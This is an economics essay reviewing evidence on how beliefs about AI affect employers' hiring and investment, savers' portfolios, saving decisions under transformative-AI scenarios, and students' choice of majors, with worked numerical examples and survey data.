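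Layoffs may also make AI less useful. Ma's team studied millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that attitudes to AI worsened sharply when companies announced AI layoffs. Companies whose employees disliked AI also tended to be less productive. Unhappy employees may use AI badly or avoid it, though people at struggling companies could be more negative about everything. If the effect is real, a company that lays off staff early makes the productivity gain it expects less likely.

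### Telling German tax advisers what software can do

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) studied how beliefs about AI affect employers' decisions by changing those beliefs at random. Comparing optimistic and pessimistic companies cannot show this effect, because the two groups may differ in many other ways. The researchers contacted every tax adviser on Germany's official register between November 2024 and April 2025 and received 1,736 usable responses. The typical firm had nine employees and revenue of about €1 million.

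The advisers first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations software could already do. The researchers then assigned each adviser at random to one of four groups. One group saw only their own answers again. The other three groups saw their answers next to expert assessments from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, covering the two junior occupations, the two senior ones or all four. Afterwards, everyone gave new estimates and answered questions about their plans.

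| Occupation | Experts' estimate of tasks software can do | Advisers who gave a lower figure | Average rise among those shown all four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 94% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 98% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89% | 9.3 points |

Nearly all the advisers had underestimated the experts' figures, and after seeing those figures they raised their estimates only part of the way toward them. They changed their minds least about senior jobs, including their own. Advisers who saw figures for only two occupations also raised their estimates for the others.

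The researchers then used the random assignment to calculate how a belief shift of this size affected plans for the next three years and some actual behaviour.

| Outcome | Without the information | Effect of the shift in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No significant change |
| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No significant change |
| Posted a vacancy, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | No significant change |
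| Expected revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Plan further staff training | 76% | +5 points |
| Plan to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 points |

When employers came to think that software could do more of their clerks' work, they expected more profit and planned more training and more AI, but they did not plan to employ fewer people. The break-even formula can explain why the same change in belief would lead to a cheap commitment but not an expensive one. Suppose an employer raises her estimate of the chance that software can replace a clerk from 30% to 43%. Suppose also that dismissing the clerk saves $40,000 if the software can do the job and costs $60,000 if it can't. Dismissal then breaks even at 60%, which is above both estimates, so she keeps the clerk. A $400 training course that is worth $1,000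 if the software works and nothing if it doesn't breaks even at 40%, so she now buys it.

Conditions in German tax advice also discourage dismissals. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so an employer who dismissed one by mistake would struggle to replace her. The government fixes many of the fees, so a firm benefits from better software mostly by serving more clients. Several advisers said that clients want personal contact, and some clients still hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox. A call centre with many applicants for each job and strong price competition might react differently to the same information.

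The evidence on actual hiring is weaker than it looks. Only about 1.3% of firms posted a vacancy in the four months studied, so there was very little hiring for the information to change. The results rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 percentage points, but a small firm that hires once every few years could have changed its plans without this showing up in the data. It is also hard to believe that firms with such a severe shortage of clerks really planned to dismiss 23% of their staff, even over three years, and some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

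There is a little more evidence that the plans to adopt AI are serious. Advisers who had never heard of AI tools for tax work could ask for a link to more information, and the belief shift raised the share who clicked on it by 2.4 percentage points, from 81%. Clicking requires no commitment, but Brüll and colleagues cite other research in which firms usually carried out their stated adoption plans.

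The experiment also changed beliefs about existing technology, not about how fast AI would improve. Before generative AI, ordinary accounting software could help with most of a tax clerk's tasks. An employer who learned that her clerks' work had been automatable for years, but still needed them, might reasonably conclude that jobs don't necessarily disappear when technology can do the work. News that AI would improve rapidly for another five years could have a larger effect on hiring, especially for jobs that take years to learn.

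### Whether exposed companies are waiting to invest

Companies may be waiting to see what AI can do before they commit money. If so, those whose work it could change most should have held back investment after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The finance chiefs' answers give some support to the idea that companies are waiting. Among those whose companies had spent nothing on AI in 2025, 42% thought the technology was immature and 33% were uncertain about its capabilities, while only 7% said they were unimpressed. Most planned to start spending within a year, which suggests they were waiting and had not decided against AI. But 36% said their workforce was untrained, a problem that waiting does not solve.

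A fall in capital expenditure at exposed companies would be weaker evidence of waiting, because it could have other causes. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* suggests that most companies rent AI through cloud services, so their use of it has little to do with their capital expenditure. A company that stops buying servers and rents the same computing power instead reports lower capital expenditure, even if its commitment to AI grows. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which would have hit exposed companies hardest if many of them were technology firms that had expanded too quickly during the pandemic.

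Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, find that after ChatGPT's release, companies whose workforces were more exposed to AI had higher share prices, but investors also demanded more extra interest on their bonds for the risk of default. This extra interest rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. They argue that ChatGPT gave these companies a real option to restructure their workforces.

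A company's shareholders and lenders can disagree about such an option because they don't share its gains and losses equally. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes $80 million, which leaves $20 million for shareholders. AI then makes it equally likely to be worth $150 million or $60 million. Shareholders get $70 million or nothing, an average of $35 million, while lenders get $80 million or $60 million, an average of $70 million. The company is worth more on average, but its lenders are worse off and will charge more for new loans. Higher borrowing costs could therefore reduce investment even at a company eager to commit. But the measured increase in borrowing costs is too small to explain much, adding only $800,000 a year to the cost of borrowing $1 billion.

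More recent data suggest that companies are not waiting. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures a company's exposure by its "AI beta" in September 2025, which is how closely its share price moves with an AI factor. Companies with an AI beta one standard deviation higher had about 9.6% higher capital expenditure afterwards, controlling for the previous year's spending. Their spending on research and development did not differ significantly.

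This does not rule out waiting in earlier years, since a company that waited for better AI in 2023 could have started investing once it arrived. Companies with high AI betas may also include suppliers of chips and electrical equipment, which invest because AI developers are buying from them. A better test would look only at companies that use AI, and would add their cloud and subscription bills to their capital expenditure. If exposed companies were waiting, this total should have fallen after 2022 and recovered as they learned more. If they had switched from owning computers to renting them, only capital expenditure should have fallen.

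## How workers and savers act on what they expect

Most people adjust their savings and careers slowly, even after changing their minds about the future, while a company can change its plans at one board meeting. Some of the best evidence on savings comes from Vanguard, a large investment firm that regularly asked its American clients what they expected from the stock market. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) matched 46,419 answers from 2017 to 2020 with the same people's account holdings.

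Clients whose forecast of the next year's share returns was one percentage point higher kept about 0.7 points more of their portfolio in shares. Theory predicts a much larger difference. In Robert Merton's 1969 model, an investor who can trade at no cost should put this fraction of her money into shares:

(expected return on shares − safe return) / (γ × variance of share returns)

Share returns have a standard deviation of about 20% a year, so their variance is 0.04. Under Merton's formula, an investor with a risk aversion (γ) of 4 should raise the fraction of her wealth in shares by 1/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points, for each extra point of expected return. The average client had $520,000 at Vanguard. If she decided that AI would add 5 points to next year's returns, she would move $162,500 into shares under the formula, but the measured response is only about $18,000. Someone who used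 the formula to infer her belief from that $18,000 would conclude that her forecast had risen by about half a point.

Extreme caution can't explain the difference. Clients would need a γ of 36 to respond so little, and Giglio and colleagues calculate that even a γ of 30 would leave them with only 5% of their money in shares. They actually held about two-thirds. Part of the explanation is that survey answers are imprecise, and correcting for this raises the response from 0.7 to 1.2. The response also varies with how investors behave:

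| Clients (corrected for imprecise answers) | Extra points in shares per point of expected return |
|---|---|
| Trade less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.7 |
| Trade more than 4% a month | 1.8 |
| Not confident in their forecast | 0.8 |
| Extremely confident | 1.4 |
| Trade a lot, log in often and are extremely confident | 3.6 |

The last group's estimate is close to the 4.2 that Merton's formula gives for a γ of 6, but it is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 6. Capital gains taxes and default investments also matter. In an earlier study of Vanguard clients whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a pension plan, 89% still had all their money in the default investment a year later. Changes in clients' forecasts hardly affected whether they traded, but did affect what they bought or sold when they traded.

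People's beliefs can also offset one another. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), in *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, asked American adults about ten things that affect their finances, including share returns, wages and life expectancy. Someone who is optimistic about shares may be just as optimistic about other investments, and so have no reason to move money between them. In their model, shareholdings respond 21% less to expected returns when such connections are included. A saver who expects AI to bring enormous change and make every investment more valuable might therefore leave her portfolio alone.

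### How much to save if transformative AI is coming

Suppose a worker expects transformative AI within ten years and is deciding whether to save an extra dollar. Assume that her γ is 2 and that the interest she earns just makes up for the wait. The dollar's value to her then depends on how much she will be able to spend:

| In ten years | Her spending | Value of the saved dollar |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | Unchanged | 1 |
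| Abundance | Four times as high | 0.06 |
| Catastrophe | None | 0 |
| AI takes her job | Half as high | 4 |

A dollar spent today is worth 1, so she should save more if the average of the last column, weighted by her probabilities, is above 1. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to no transformative AI and a 20% chance to catastrophe. If she splits the other 60% into 35% for abundance and 25% for losing her job, the saved dollar is worth 1.22, and she should save more. If she splits it into 45% and 15%, the saved dollar is worth 0.83, and she should spend more. The turning point is about a 19% chance of losing her job. Two workers can therefore agree on when AI will arrive and how likely it is to kill them, but still have good reason to change their saving in opposite directions.

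The result also depends on γ, which measures how much she minds being poor. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth only twice as much to her when her spending halves, so she should spend more even in the first case.

The argument for saving is stronger if AI gives a lasting advantage to people who already own capital. If her savings would triple in value whenever transformative AI arrives without a catastrophe, the turning point falls from 19% to about 6%. Shares in AI companies might pay off this way, unless demand for them as a hedge has already made them too expensive.

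### Saving to get ahead of everyone else

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, works out what would happen if everyone saved for this reason. In his model, AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of them is proportional to

(k/K)^λ

where k is the household's capital at that moment, K is the average household's capital, and λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more of the wages. If λ is 2, it gets 21% more. Economic growth also speeds up, because productivity starts to rise by 30% a year instead of 1.8%.

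If two households have $100,000 each and λ is 1, each gets 50% of the future wages. If one saves another $20,000, its share rises to about 55%. If both do, each still gets 50%, and each has given up $20,000 of spending, though they earn a return on the extra capital. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

He takes the chance of transformative AI arriving in each year from two sources, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Metaculus. One-year interest rates then start at these levels:

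| How wealth affects the share of future wages | Cotra's forecast | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| Much more than in proportion (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise even though people are saving so much, because capital brings a claim on future wages and a loan does not. A household with money to lend could buy capital instead, so borrowers have to pay enough interest to make up for the claim the household gives up.

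The assumption about wages affects saving even more than it affects interest rates. Without competition, households expect to be so much richer later that they consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, running down their capital. With competition, they start by saving about 80% of output. Maresca admits this is extreme and expects limits on borrowing, differing beliefs or more gradual automation would make the saving rate more realistic.

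All households in Maresca's 2025 model start with the same wealth and beliefs, and the supply of AI labour is fixed, so saving cannot pay for more of it or bring it sooner. The race to save would be less wasteful if savings paid for data centres that sped up useful AI. In Maresca's later model, safe interest rates fall rather than rise, so even the direction of the effect depends on the assumptions. Actual real interest rates are far lower than they would be in a race like the one in the 2025 model. Most savers probably don't expect transformative AI soon, or don't think their wealth when it arrives will decide their share of what it produces.

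### What worried workers say about saving

Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI seem, if anything, to expect to save less. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses surveys from December 2024 and December 2025. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21% between the two surveys. Workers worried about AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than unworried workers with similar incomes, ages and other characteristics.

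Economists would normally predict the opposite, because someone who might lose her income has a reason to save while she still earns. They call this precautionary saving. The worker in the earlier example saved more because she faced a higher chance of losing her job to AI.

But a worker can save more only if she has money to spare and some time before the loss. The researchers suggest that many worried workers were already short of money or expected to be soon. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than the year before expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of the others. After allowing for other differences, being able to afford less had about twice the effect of worrying about AI. Age also mattered, with worried workers over 45 being 21 percentage points more likely to expect lower saving than younger workers who weren't worried.

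The question may miss some precautionary saving because it compares next year with this year. A worker who usually saves 10% of her pay, has raised this to 20% because of AI, and plans to save 15% next year would correctly say she expects to save less. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study also counts saving separately from investing, so someone who buys shares as a precaution instead of adding to her bank account could appear to be saving less.

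An expected saving rate is only what a worker says she will save, and if she predicts lower saving, she may only mean that she expects higher bills. Bank and pension records from before and after she became worried would be much better evidence of what she did.

### Telling workers what AI will do

As with the German tax advisers, an experiment can show whether beliefs about AI change people's plans only if it changes those beliefs. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, and each group was given a different date for the arrival of transformative AI, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

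Taken together, the forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology. They had little effect on when people expected this to happen, and none on support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the forecast for 2060 had a statistically significant effect on worry about job loss. The researchers think it may have seemed more believable than the others. That is plausible, since in 2024 the 2026 forecast was for less than three years ahead, but one significant result and two insignificant ones don't prove that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the others did.

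The experiment barely changed people's estimates of when automation would arrive, so it provides little evidence about what they would do if they became convinced that it was close. The respondents had also had less time than people in 2026 to see what AI could do at work.

In mid-2024, Aoki, Park and colleagues told some full-time employees in the United States and Japan that AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others that it could replace 47% (*Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, 2025). The employees revised their estimates in response. Those in Japan who came to expect more replacement became more willing to use generative AI at work, but those in the United States became no more willing to use it or learn about it.

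The American employees came to expect their own jobs to require fewer skills, which may be why they saw less point in learning. A worker who expects rapid progress should study a skill if AI will make it more valuable, but not if AI will make it unnecessary. But willingness to use a tool is a very small commitment, and the experiment did not track what people did afterward. The figures the researchers gave participants were also blunter than the original estimates, which counted jobs exposed to automation, not jobs that AI would definitely replace.

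Better evidence may come from two registered trials. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) studies how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning. It was planned to finish at the end of September 2026. Its design is secret so that participants don't learn what it is testing, and the trial registry lists no results. *Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026) describes an experiment that will tell some undergraduates at a large state university how generative AI has changed various occupations. The researchers will then use university records to track which courses and majors the students choose, and will follow them into employment.

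### Choosing what to study

A degree is one of the largest commitments most people make, and students can't resell it if AI makes it worthless. Suppose a four-year degree costs $100,000, including lost pay, and then raises a graduate's income by $20,000 a year for up to 40 years. If AI has a 10% chance each year, starting now, of permanently eliminating this advantage, a new student can expect to receive the extra income for an average of 5.8 years, or $116,000. At 15% a year, she can expect only $59,000, so the money alone would not justify enrolling.

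A one-year course that costs $25,000 and adds $5,000 a year to earnings takes just as long to pay for itself after graduation. At a 15% risk, though, it would bring in about $24,000, almost its full cost, because AI has less time to overtake the student before she finishes. Expecting fast progress is therefore a better reason to avoid long training than to avoid all training.

Barshay (2026), in *Americans may have soured on college*, reports that American college enrolment has so far remained steady even though public opinion of college has worsened. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) puts total enrolment in autumn 2026 at 0.2% above the previous year. But enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, while enrolment in health subjects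 rose at all three levels.

A 12% fall in one year is large, because most students in a four-year programme chose it at least a year earlier. If all four classes were the same size, the number of new students would have to fall by about half to cause this on its own, though some existing students probably switched subjects or left as well. *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (National Student Clearinghouse, 2026) reports that 85.0% of computer science students who started a bachelor's degree in 2024 returned for a second autumn, the lowest rate among the ten largest fields.

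Computing enrollment may have fallen for reasons other than AI. Michigan Public (2026) attributes part of the decline in graduate computing to visa problems for foreign students and cancelled research funding. These can't explain much of the drop at two-year colleges, which have few foreign students, but layoffs at technology companies could. A student who avoids computing because graduates can't find jobs today is responding to the current market and may have no forecast about AI.

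Lichtenberg (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that found students were leaving the majors most exposed to AI. But *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), found no general move away from exposed degrees. Engineering ranks as highly exposed, yet its enrolment rose. Data science and data analytics are growing too, with nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*. The simplest explanation is that students are avoiding traditional computer science in particular, perhaps because they have heard so much about AI writing code. EIG also points out that an exposure score measures which tasks AI might do, not how many people employers will need.

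Student surveys suggest a larger reaction to AI than enrolment data do, at least when they ask what students are considering or planning. Nearly half of students have considered changing their major because of AI, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*. Almost a third were changing their career plans in an August survey described in Stillman's *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (2026). In the poll covered by Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), only 16% said they had changed their major because of AI.

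Among technology students, 25% had changed majors because of AI, compared with 16% of students overall. If the poll classified students by their current subject, anyone who had left technology would count under another field, so this 25% must have moved into technology or between technology subjects. That would mean students who change majors because of AI aren't always trying to avoid it.

In a survey of Dartmouth College students for *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), 84% of respondents said that AI was changing jobs in the field they hoped to enter rather than eliminating them. A student who believes this has more reason to choose different courses than to give up her subject. But Dartmouth is highly selective, and students elsewhere may be less confident.

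### People who changed their plans

Josephine Timperman, a student at Miami University in Ohio, chose business analytics because she thought specialised skills would help her find a good job. Gecker and Sanders (2026) report in *College students wary of the job market are changing course* that she began to reconsider because AI can now easily automate the basic statistics and coding she was learning. Growing numbers of other students are enrolling in data analytics, presumably with a different view of which skills will last.

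People who expect transformative AI soon have sometimes made bigger changes. In the forum thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a programmer describes giving up a plan to retire early. They lived very cheaply in their twenties to save as much as possible, but now spend more and expect to work until AI makes them obsolete. Another reason was that they had disliked not working when they took time off during the pandemic. A particle physicist was moving into AI alignment research, partly to help others and partly to keep themselves, their family and their friends from dying.

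Other contributors changed less. One was planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand, partly because of shorter AI timelines, but still meant to build up savings and retire early, because working without that security would make them anxious. Another worried less about retirement savings than before. These contributors chose to answer a question about AI on a forum where many members expect it to transform the world, so their answers help explain why people make such changes but don't show how common the changes are.

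A young doctor in India decided against radiology because AI was getting good at reading images, and against surgery because robots were improving. Psychiatry seemed safer because patients value human contact. The doctor also ruled out any specialist training that would take more than ten years, and planned to move to a richer country that could afford to support people who lost their jobs to AI.

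The doctor thought AI would probably advance quickly and either solve everyone's problems or kill everyone, and that savings would make no difference in either case. The doctor still prepared for the less likely case, in which slower progress left people out of work for years, because savings would matter only then.
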